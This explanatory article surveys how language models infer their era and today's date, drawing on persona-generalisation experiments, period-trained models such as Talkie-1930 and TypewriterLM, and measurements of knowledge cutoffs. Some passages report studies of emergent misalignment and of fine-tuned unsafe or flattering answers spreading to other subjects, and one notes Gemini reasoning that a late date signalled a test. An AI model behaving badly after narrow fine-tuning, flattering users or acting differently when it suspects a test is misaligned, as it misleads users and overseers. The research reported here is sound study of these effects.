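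The explanation may still be right about the early part of training. Fine-tuning changes a model in small steps, and a shift towards the nineteenth century may be an easy first step because it makes all the obsolete names somewhat more likely at once. If training stops before the model has learned the narrow rule precisely, some of the shift could remain. This is conjecture. Recording the persona rate throughout fine-tuning on the bird names would help test it.

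A second explanation is that a general persona is simpler than one that applies only to birds, because the narrow version needs an extra condition. Berczi and colleagues describe this as a Bayesian Occam's razor, in which a broad concept does better because it explains many different pieces of evidence. This argument works well for their biographical facts, which cover family, food, music and daily habits, but less well for bird names, since every example is the same kind of evidence and a narrow rule covers them all.

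In small models, the narrow rule in fact seems to be the easier one to learn, since obsolete names alone seldom produced the persona. Clarke and colleagues build this into a simple regression model. They assume that fine-tuning attributes whatever is unusual about the answers to the task, here naming birds, because the task takes up much more of the text than the name Michael does. The added examples have the same task without the obsolete names, which leaves "Michael" as the only explanation. The fraction of the trait that appears when the name comes up in an ordinary question is

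$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ is the number of examples with the trait, and $n_c$ is the number without it. $q$ measures how closely the two kinds of task match, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task or the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 examples with the trait give an $L$ of 3% on their own. Adding 100,000 matching examples raises $L$ to 76%, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

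The formula fits two important results, that adding other bird names has a large effect and that general instructions have none. But it can't account for the original finding, in which GPT-4.1 had only the obsolete names and no trigger. The regression model would attribute those names to the bird-naming task, so the persona shouldn't appear in answers about anything else.

The formula also takes the trait as given. It doesn't explain why a model trained on examples of someone using old bird names would generalise to old views on money or medicine. Some form of persona selection still seems necessary to explain that. The two ideas are compatible because the model would learn to associate old names with an old-fashioned speaker in pre-training, while the mix of fine-tuning data would determine whether it applies that association outside bird-naming.

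### Is it ordinary learning?

A third explanation is that models simply generalise most to prompts that resemble their training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) makes this argument about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly more widely. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. Prompts further from that average brought out less bad behaviour after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.731 over 12 settings.

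For the bird names, this predicts more nineteenth-century answers to the question about managing forests and wildlife than to the one about money and banking. But distance can't explain why adding current names took Qwen3-8B from 8.1% to 71.9%. The added requests were also about naming birds, so the distance between the training prompts and the test questions would hardly have changed.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found another regularity. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared there and in other subjects. The two rates followed the relationship

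$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ were 0.5, for example, a 50% rate in the trained subject would correspond to 16% in the other, and 98% would correspond to about 50%. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted different models and training settings.

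The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that a model that learns the obsolete names more thoroughly doesn't necessarily show the period persona more often elsewhere. A model trained on 5,000 examples with obsolete names showed the persona much less than one trained on 100 such examples and 4,900 with current names, though it had presumably learned to give the obsolete names at least as reliably. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't vary the mix of examples in this way, so the line they found may hold only while the mix stays the same.

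How far a trained behaviour spreads also depends on the behaviour. Training only the last three layers of a model made unsafe answers spread less to other subjects than training only the first three did, but the choice of layers generally made no difference to the spread of flattery. Neither result is much help in predicting how far a period persona should spread.

The context during training may matter as well. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each with one of 15 system prompts, to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user. The further a system prompt moved the model's activations from those of its default persona, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers first trained a model to respond to a playful system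 prompt as it would by default, behaviours it later learned under that prompt spread more widely. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation.

This suggests that training on old bird names under a system prompt set in 1838 would leave the ordinary assistant more modern than training on them with no such prompt. It doesn't explain why the persona mostly stayed with Michael. A name and a colon are a very small change from the default, so on that reasoning the persona should have spread to everyone. Zhao, Wu and colleagues used only one context in each round of training, whereas the bird-name data trained the model to respond differently to different people.

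These explanations must also allow for large differences between very similar models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the same insecure-code fine-tuning on copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly over pre-training. The researchers conjecture that the representations behind this kind of generalisation can suddenly break or recover. If the representations that link old words to an old-fashioned speaker behave the same way, the difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B may have little to do with size, and a persona that one version of a model picks up from bird names could be missing from the next.

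## Models trained only on text from before a given date

Models trained only on text from before a given date are a useful control for studying how models infer their era. When a modern model with a nineteenth-century persona mentions something too recent, it may have inferred the wrong era, or it may have inferred the right one and still used what it learned about later periods. A period-trained model has, in principle, no later knowledge to use, so its answers show what era a model infers it is in when its training text ends early.

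Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that modern models "cannot forget", and that no prompt can fully remove their hindsight. They compare such a model to a historian writing about the Munich Agreement of 1938, who can't un-know the war that followed.

### Three projects

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
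| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, from 1700 on | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, between 1913 and 1946 |

Talkie-1930 is the largest of the three. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe its training text as English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States.

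Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the training text, which comparing GPT-1914 with GPT-4o could not do. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues did not compare what year the two models assume, which would be the most direct use of the pair as a control.

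Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM for *A Language Model from 1913*. Nearly 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, and most of it dates from 1800 to 1900. Ranke-4B, from Göttlich and colleagues' group in Zurich, is a family of models with different cutoff dates, so researchers could put the same question to versions with cutoffs before and after a war.

### How later text gets in

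If documents are misdated, a model meant to be trained on one period can end up learning from text written in another. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* reports how reliable such dates are. The researchers matched authors in Project Gutenberg's catalogue to their entries in Wikidata, a public database, and asked Llama 3.3 70B when each work was written. On 1,054 works that the researchers had dated by hand, Llama was within one year for 63% and within ten years for 81%. GPT-4o was within one year for 82%.

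The study's periods are 30 to 70 years long, so many of these errors do no harm. But the hand-dated works were published between 1550 and 1850, and the training text runs from 1750 to 1940, so the accuracy for 1850 to 1940 is unknown.

Dating a document too early can let text from after the cutoff into the training data, while dating it too late only excludes a usable document. Göttlich's group therefore drops documents whose source gives an uncertain date and, where several dates are possible, uses the latest, as Göttlich explained in *History LLMs*, an online discussion started by iamwil (2025). During training, the group also checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

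A correctly dated document can still contain text from later periods. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface from 1960. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scans. Levine and colleagues found that transcription software based on vision-language models tends to invent modern facts and insert them into old pages. Conventional software avoids this, but it makes so many errors that a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that figure to about 70%.

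To catch later text that filtering by date misses, Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to detect anachronistic n-grams and used it to filter out whole documents. This is a practical use of text dating, but it probably misses some long books with a two-page modern preface, because the preface adds very little to the book's word counts.

Some text from after the cutoff date got into Talkie's training data. When someone asked Talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three New Deal laws. It dated two of them to 1935, though both are from 1933. According to Levine and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version can also give some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

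Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks to library records, which often date a journal or other series by the year it began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume that describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed a filter set at 1913. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, and a much later volume probably taught an early version of TypewriterLM about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The tracing isn't certain, because TypewriterLM dated the Czechoslovak republic to November 27, while the *Mineral Resources* volume gives October 18.

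### Measuring the leaks

One way to look for leaks is to measure how much a description of an event surprises the model:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description and year})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. It rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On Luo and colleagues' own list of events from 1700 to 2025, Talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 before its cutoff and 1.60 after.

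These results show that the models lack most later knowledge, but they can't rule out small leaks of later text into the training data. A model with a 1930 cutoff would assign a low probability to a sentence about a space probe even if a few stray documents had mentioned one, because the sentence's words are so rare in the rest of the training text.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. Their stricter standard required an answer to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the looser one required only the detail. Talkie's conversational version met the stricter standard for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and 0.0% of those after it.

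Talkie's answer about Roosevelt shows that it learned from some later text, despite the 0.0% result. A model that gets two of three New Deal dates wrong will often fail a test that requires the exact year. And if it can answer only a third of the questions about events it was supposed to learn, it will miss nearly all the questions about events described on just a few misdated pages.

*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* has a partial solution to this. Its test with dated word senses, in which a model has to supply the last word of a dictionary's example sentence, compares success on senses from after a model's period with success on earlier ones:

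$$\text{normalised leakage} = \frac{\text{share of later senses completed}}{\text{share of earlier senses completed}}$$

The correction matters because a better model will complete more of both. A model can guess some later senses. For example, the model trained from scratch on text from 1750 to 1820 ranked "silver" about twelfth as the ending of "three gold and a", although the dictionary's first record of "silver" for a silver medal is from 1960.

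The same division works for Luo and colleagues' events. The table uses their looser standard.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 8.8% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Talkie-1930, conversational | 53.3% | 0.9% | 2% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| TypewriterLM, conversational | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| GPT-1900, conversational | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1% |

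The ratios are rough because the highest figure for later events, 0.9%, represents only about nine correct answers, some of which could be lucky guesses. They do suggest that TypewriterLM isn't cleaner than Talkie, even though its conversational version correctly answered a smaller share of questions about later events than Talkie's did. But all these models have so little later knowledge that it can't explain much of how they place themselves in time.

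### A century of text and no single present

A model trained only on text from before a given date may answer with a much earlier year when asked what year it is. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) asked Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, for the current year 100 times, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked for the current president, Talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, and sometimes James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him. Breen argues that such a model is a "free-floating index" of ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries rather than a person from 1930.

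Talkie's surprisal rises only for events after 1930, so the year it typically gives is about seventy years away from the point where its knowledge ends.

Talkie's forecasts show the same drift. Its description of 2026 included a Europe of a billion people and iron railways, where "winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London", and steamships that would cross between London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners were already making the crossing in under five days by 1929, so ten days would be a reasonable figure for about 1860 but a poor forecast from 1930.

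Yet when asked about a second world war, Talkie answered as if it were the 1920s. Its answer called one unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it mentioned possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. The question is an era cue, since nobody asks about a second world war before the first. The question about Roosevelt may have been a cue too. It referred to 1936 in the past tense, which suggests a text from after 1936 and could have brought out knowledge that the question about a future war did not.

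But the forecasts aren't consistent. Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, reports that in one user's test Talkie predicted that there would be a world war in 1936 and that the sun would stop shining by 1999.

Breen also found that the wording of a request could change which period's style Talkie wrote in. When a request for a poem capitalized the D in "Discoveries", Talkie produced Victorian rhyme. More modern phrasing produced something closer to the 1920s, and eighteenth-century phrasing produced a more traditional rhyme scheme. This is the closest thing to the missing experiment on wording alone, but it is informal and covers only a few poems. It also doesn't show whether the assumed year changed along with the style.

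TypewriterLM also mixes periods in its definitions of words. It defined "train" as carriages behind a locomotive, but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. Its definition of "matches" did not mention the kind that people strike.

Landymore quotes David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's builders, as explaining that Talkie has no system prompt and that such models can't yet "introspect well enough to figure out their cut-off date". Duvenaud thus accepts Breen's observation and attributes it to a lack of ability. But a spread of years isn't necessarily a failure. "What year is it?" contains almost no era cues, so a model that predicts text well should spread its answers over the periods in its training text. If that text were spread evenly from 1800 to 1930, the median answer would be 1865. The model should favor the end of the range only if it is meant to be an assistant answering someone now.

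The training text may not fully explain the 1860 date, though. Underwood and colleagues think that Talkie's text leans towards the later decades, which should make the median later. One of the books used to make Talkie conversational, *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, is from 1859. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model gives when asked depends on its fine-tuning data, while its verb tenses follow its pre-training text. Running their tense test on Talkie's base model would help separate the two influences. If the base model continues "In 1900 there" with "was", the etiquette books are a likely source of the earlier date.

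As a remedy, Breen suggests training models on shorter periods. The diachronic study trained five such models. Each predicted text from its own period best and did steadily worse on text further away in either direction. One of the test sentences, from 1837, concerns a disease of pigs "which the people called cholera". The model for 1750 to 1820 ranked "cholera" about 12th as the missing word, while those for 1820 to 1850 and 1910 to 1940 didn't have it in their top 100. The researchers connect this to a change in the word's meaning, from various stomach illnesses to one human disease. The Llama models they fine-tuned on the same text ranked it between 11th and 19th in every period, so those rankings don't show the change.

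Shorter periods leave less text to train on. Each of the five models was trained on only 10 million tokens, and they chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 70% to 74% of the time, compared with up to 84% for the fine-tuned versions of Llama.

A narrower period also wouldn't settle whose viewpoint the model has. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, most of the people they described were men, many lived in London, and they tended to have professions such as physician or journalist. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in Talkie. These objections limit what historians can learn about public opinion from the models, but they matter less for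 how a model arrives at a date.

### Does conversational training bring the present back?

Developers usually make a base model conversational by fine-tuning it on conversations with a modern assistant. Doing this to a model trained only on older text would teach it modern facts and style, and a modern idea of what an assistant is.

Levine and colleagues first trained the model Talkie to follow instructions using books whose layout already pairs a request with a response, including etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers to invented prompts and trained Talkie towards the answers it preferred. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

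Talkie's developers concede that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After training on such feedback, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a web article.

There is little sign that the training added many later facts. In Luo and colleagues' test, the conversational version gave correct details for six times as many earlier events as the base model, but only three times as many later ones. It had probably learned mainly to answer questions using information the base model already had. Its writing didn't become more modern overall. In Underwood and colleagues' benchmark, which states a date, the average error fell from 30.2 years too modern to 12.6, although part of that improvement must come from following instructions better. Breen thinks the etiquette books pulled Talkie's conversation back towards "the late Victorian parlor",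 while the base model handles the 1920s perfectly well.

Attitudes are harder to check than facts. A judge that prefers balanced or cautious answers could make a model's opinions more modern without adding any later facts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests wouldn't detect social values from after 1913.

Luo and colleagues' own method controls the answers more tightly. Every answer in TypewriterLM's conversational training data had to consist of words from one passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after the cutoff. The researchers then fine-tuned TypewriterLM itself to write questions. After another model removed the incoherent question-answer pairs, 287,860 more remained.

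The rule keeps out words such as "television", but it can't exclude a modern combination of old words, such as "primary driver". Modern models also still influenced which pairs went into the data. The strictness may also have made the answers worse. In 376 comparisons, GPT-4o-mini preferred the better of the two TypewriterLM versions to GPT-1900 only 46.5% of the time, although GPT-1900 is less than half its size. But GPT-1900 had learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely, and GPT-4o-mini may be biased toward answers that sound like its own.

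Ranke-4B's developers similarly aim to teach the model to converse while changing the value judgements from its pre-training as little as possible, an aim that SourcePulse's *history-llms* calls "uncontaminated bootstrapping". Levine and colleagues hope eventually to replace Claude as the judge with models trained on period text. That would remove one source of modern influence, but a judge that could not infer whether it was 1860 or 1930 would have no basis for favouring answers from the end of the period.

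## How models estimate their own knowledge cutoff and today's date

An assistant needs both its knowledge cutoff and today's date, but its training data doesn't directly supply either. When asked for their training cutoff, most models give a date that is too early, sometimes by two years or more. A model that isn't told today's date can only estimate it by adding the time that has probably passed to its estimated cutoff, so an error in the cutoff carries over to the estimate of today's date.

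### Why the last months look empty

People keep writing about a month for years after it ends, in reviews, court cases, histories and passing remarks. A model's training data therefore contains only the earliest text about the months just before its cutoff. Suppose that half of everything people will ever write about a month appears within a year, half of the remainder in the next year, and so on (an invented rate). For a month that ended $k$ months before the cutoff, the model has seen this share of the text:

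$$s(k) = 1 - 2^{-k/12}$$

Coverage of a month two years before the cutoff is 75% of the usual amount, falling to 50% at one year, 29% at six months and 6% at one month. A model that placed its cutoff where coverage drops below about 30% would be six months too early. The drop should be smaller for major news than for a new version of a software library, because newspapers cover major news heavily right away.

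Some developers publish cutoffs that account for how little training data covers the final months. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, a compilation of developers' documentation, lists both a "reliable" cutoff and a training cutoff for several Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a reliable cutoff of August 2025 and a training cutoff of January 2026, while Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and a training cutoff of July 2025. Anthropic's help page gives the reliable date for Sonnet 4.6 but the training date for Haiku 4.5, and describes both as the date the training data ran to.

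Old copies of web pages make the problem worse. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues measured how well models predicted dated versions of the same documents. They used this to estimate a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it actually knows a subject, which was often much earlier than the stated cutoff. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, explains that even a recent web crawl includes outdated pages. Software that removes near-duplicates doesn't reliably keep the newest version.

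Newspaper articles gave a cleaner result. The last web crawl in the Pile, a public training collection, is from early 2020, and models trained on it were worse at predicting *New York Times* articles published from that point on. Newspaper articles seldom change after publication, while encyclopedia pages go through many versions. This may be why van Adrichem and colleagues got much better cutoff estimates from verb tense than from versions of Wikipedia pages.

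### Asking a model for its cutoff

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, compared models' stated cutoffs with their answers to questions about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions, and kept 1,713 whose answers they judged hard to predict in advance. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They instructed models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

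The researchers then put each model's scores in order of date and searched for breaks, the points where its average score shifts. The algorithm chooses the number of breaks $m$ and their positions to minimise

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} C_j + \beta m$$

$C_j$ measures how much the scores in one stretch vary around their average, and $\beta$ is a penalty for each break that keeps the algorithm from adding breaks to fit noise.

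xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. The algorithm found breaks on November 18, 2024 and January 1, 2025, and the share of questions that Grok-4 declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. That fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. Asked directly, Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early. (The paper's table has October 2023.) The next table compares several models, using the last break as the measured cutoff.

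| Model | Self-reported | Vendor-stated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | November 2023 | August 2024 | May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |

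Pęzik and colleagues list vendor-stated cutoffs for 23 models. When asked for their cutoff, 17 models gave an earlier date than the vendor did, 6 gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The median gap was nine months.

Thin coverage could explain a gap of several months, but not GPT-OSS-120B's answer, which is two years before even its measured cutoff. A more likely cause is copying, since a model that has read many chatbots' answers about their cutoffs may repeat a common one. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model whose answers people posted widely online. Six other models gave September or October 2021 at least some of the time, and five models besides GPT-4o gave October 2023, which is GPT-4o's cutoff. This is conjecture, but it would explain why unrelated models give the same few dates.

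The four Llama models in the comparison gave exactly the cutoff date that Meta states, although their measured knowledge ended three to nine months earlier. They probably learned the date in post-training. A self-reported cutoff can therefore be a memorized date, right or wrong, rather than an estimate from what the model knows.

The measured cutoffs have problems too. The algorithm found an extra break in Claude Sonnet 4's scores in February 2023, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest could mark the end of an early stage of training. But at least eleven models from nine companies have a break on February 19 or 26 of that year. Harder questions from that point on, or a data source shared by the models, are more likely explanations than nine companies stopping data collection within a week of each other.

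Refusals can also be mistaken for ignorance, since a model may have learned in post-training to decline questions about anything after a certain date. *TiEBe* (2025), another test of recall for news events, found that most models declined far more questions about 2023 to 2025 than about earlier periods. One of them, Sabiá-3, also declined an unusually high number of questions about events well before its stated cutoff.

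### What a model claims to know

A model can be wrong about its cutoff and still recognize which individual facts it doesn't know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this in October 2026 with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each model first picked a value from three or four options. In a separate prompt, it picked a value together with a claim that it either knew the value or was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers dropped the numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would give the right answer, leaving 1,340 facts. Guessing would get about 27% of these right.

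| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |

The first two columns aren't strictly comparable because the claims cover all 2,226 facts, but that can't explain a gap as large as GPT-5's. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know 5%. Qian and colleagues conclude that such models know more than they claim. But part of the gap may be reasonable caution. The wrong options were about one typical month's change apart, so a model with a fairly good idea of a price could pick the right option without knowing the exact price. "I do not know this value" would then be accurate, even if the model went on to guess correctly.

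The researchers also estimated when knowledge and claims each ended. They put the end of knowledge at the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and the level expected from guessing. For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, so by this measure it didn't place its cutoff too early. That quarter also matches its stated cutoff of September 2024.

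Llama 3.3's accuracy was no better than guessing on facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but its answers still claimed knowledge of facts dated up to the first quarter of 2023. GPT-4o's claims extended one quarter past its actual knowledge, or six quarters with a different threshold. So models tend to place their cutoff too early when researchers ask for a date, but this tendency doesn't reliably carry over to claims about individual facts.

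The two tests also give different end dates for Llama 3.3's knowledge, September 2023 for news and mid-2021 for economic figures. Both may be right, because far more pages repeat who won an election than the average exchange rate for a given month. A single cutoff date hides these differences between subjects. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* likewise warns that a model's knowledge is thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche".

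### Working out today's date

Even a model with a perfect estimate of its cutoff would be wrong to treat that date as the present. Nobody can use a model before its training data ends, and most people use it well after. Suppose a developer releases a model $r$ months after its cutoff, people use it evenly for $u$ months, and the model places its cutoff $b$ months too early, at $\hat{c}$. The average date of a conversation is then

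$$E[\text{today}] = \hat{c} + b + r + \frac{u}{2}$$

If a model is released six months after its cutoff and used evenly over the next 12 months, its conversations take place 6 to 18 months after the cutoff, or 12 months on average. If the model also places its cutoff six months too early, it should add 18 months to that date to estimate today's date.

A model whose knowledge seems to end in January 2025 should estimate that its real cutoff is around July 2025 and its release around January 2026. It should then assume that today is some time in 2026, with July as the best single guess. If it answered "2025" because that is the last year it knows about, it would be wrong in every conversation after its release.

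The assumed gap of six months between cutoff and release ($r$) is about right for older models; the median is seven months in the dates that Pęzik and colleagues list. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues noted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that the gap was shrinking, and it now seems to be much shorter at Anthropic. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 is dated April 16, 2026, two and a half months after the end of the model's reliable knowledge. For Claude Fable 5.1 the gap is two months. With $r = 2$ and no error in the cutoff, the expected date is eight months after the cutoff instead of 12. A new model's training data describes the release schedules of older models, so a model that learned $r$ from them would guess a date slightly too late.

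The assumption of even use is also rough. The average date is earlier if most people switch to a successor within a few months, and later if programmers keep an old model running for years. The correction $b$ is the hardest part to get right because it should be about zero for GPT-5's claims about individual facts but two years for the cutoff that GPT-OSS-120B reports.

The same reasoning applies when a model is given a date. The model should treat a date 6 to 18 months after its cutoff as normal, not as a sign of a broken clock or a fictional setting.

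### Models that reject the right date

Gemini 3 fell short of this standard in November 2025, when it rejected the date Andrej Karpathy gave it. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the test took place the day before the model's release. The model's pre-training data had ended about ten and a half months earlier, a gap well within the expected range.

The episode is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account, in which he suspected that the system prompt was out of date. If it was, it may have stated an earlier date, and the model had some reason to trust that date over the user's claim. With search off, the model also could not check the date.

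In Jeff Kaufman's examples from February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro doubted the date even though search was on and at least one of the prompts stated the date correctly. When Kaufman asked which language models were at the frontier, its reasoning treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in the search results as "speculative". When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered a wrong system clock, a request for predictions, and the possibility that it was "a future model with future data". The last possibility is close to the truth, because a model is always used later than most of its training data implies. Some of its reasoning also treated the late date as a sign of a test. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* concludes that the model starts out convinced that it's 2024.

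A model that has today's date wrong can make mistakes in ordinary work, even when nobody asks about the date. In May 2025, a programmer reported in *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches, as in "supabase cli macos homebrew 2024". Such searches would favour pages about old versions of the software. In January 2026, a user of Google's AI Studio reported in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* that a model shown a picture of a log with a 2026 date treated the date as a bug. A model that edits code might "fix" a correct date.

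People post such stories because they are strange, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. But they show that it affected models from two companies and lasted into 2026.

### What developers do about it

The usual remedy is to tell the model the date. This seemed to help in the Cursor case, and a reply in the AI Studio discussion also recommends it. Anthropic's system prompts include both the date and instructions for using it. Under the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt, when a fact may have changed, such as who holds an office, the model should give the latest answer it knows, acknowledge that it may be outdated, and direct the person to web search. It shouldn't mention its cutoff when that isn't relevant. The Fable 5.1 prompt adds that people can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier message that gives a different cutoff "may be accurate".

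Google's advice to programmers is blunter. One of its suggested prompts for Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced on the site Tabbit, instructs the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries. It ends with "Remember it is 2026 this year", and the programmer's software has to keep the year up to date. Another line states that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. These lines give the model both dates it would otherwise have to estimate, and the search instruction is meant to prevent the kind of mistake that the Cursor user reported.

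These remedies have limits. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, stating the date seldom changed the year implied by verb tenses, and Kaufman's examples show that a model can dismiss accurate search results as fiction. None of the instructions help when a programmer calls a model directly and leaves out the date.

Training could cover that case. A reader of Kaufman's post suggested that developers teach models to expect their knowledge to be months out of date, and to expect search results to surprise them as they would a person who had spent those months in a cave. The reader also proposed training small add-ons for different periods and switching to a new one each month. It would be simpler to teach the model to add the expected delay to its cutoff, as in the formula above. This would keep working as the model aged if training also taught it to prefer a stated date whenever it had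 one.

### Old answers to current questions

A model needs to estimate today's date to judge how many of its facts are likely to be out of date. Suppose a job changes hands at random, once every two years on average. The chance that the last holder the model knows of has left is 22% six months after the cutoff and 53% after 18 months. A model that assumes today is its cutoff date has no reason to allow for such changes.

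Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, define nostalgia bias as over-reliance on older text and neophilia bias as too much emphasis on novelty and future trends. They measure how many bits per character a model needs to predict text from different months, and count it as nostalgia if the number rises as the text gets closer to the model's release. Models showed more nostalgia on BBC news than on Wikipedia, which is unsurprising because about 92% of a sample of the BBC texts concerned recent events, while about 98% of the Wikipedia sample was historical. In a separate test with questions about events, they found that the models' knowledge was skewed towards the past.

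Zhu and colleagues treat a model's release date as its cutoff, so the months between the end of training and the release count as part of the model's past, although it was not trained on text from them. Even an unbiased model would do worse on text from those months and look nostalgic. Changes in the text itself can also distort this measure. Scientific papers became much easier to predict around March 2024, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to people writing more like chatbots.

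Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of expired facts inside six models with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024. They used 3,511 questions about jobs and ownership, such as who coaches a football club. Imagine that a club's coach was A until 2020, B until 2023 and C since then. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, asked about 2026, there are several ways to be wrong:

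| Answer | What it is |
|---|---|
| A | Stale recall: someone who had already left by the cutoff |
| B | The right answer at the cutoff, now out of date |
| D, who never coached the club | Confabulation: an invented answer |

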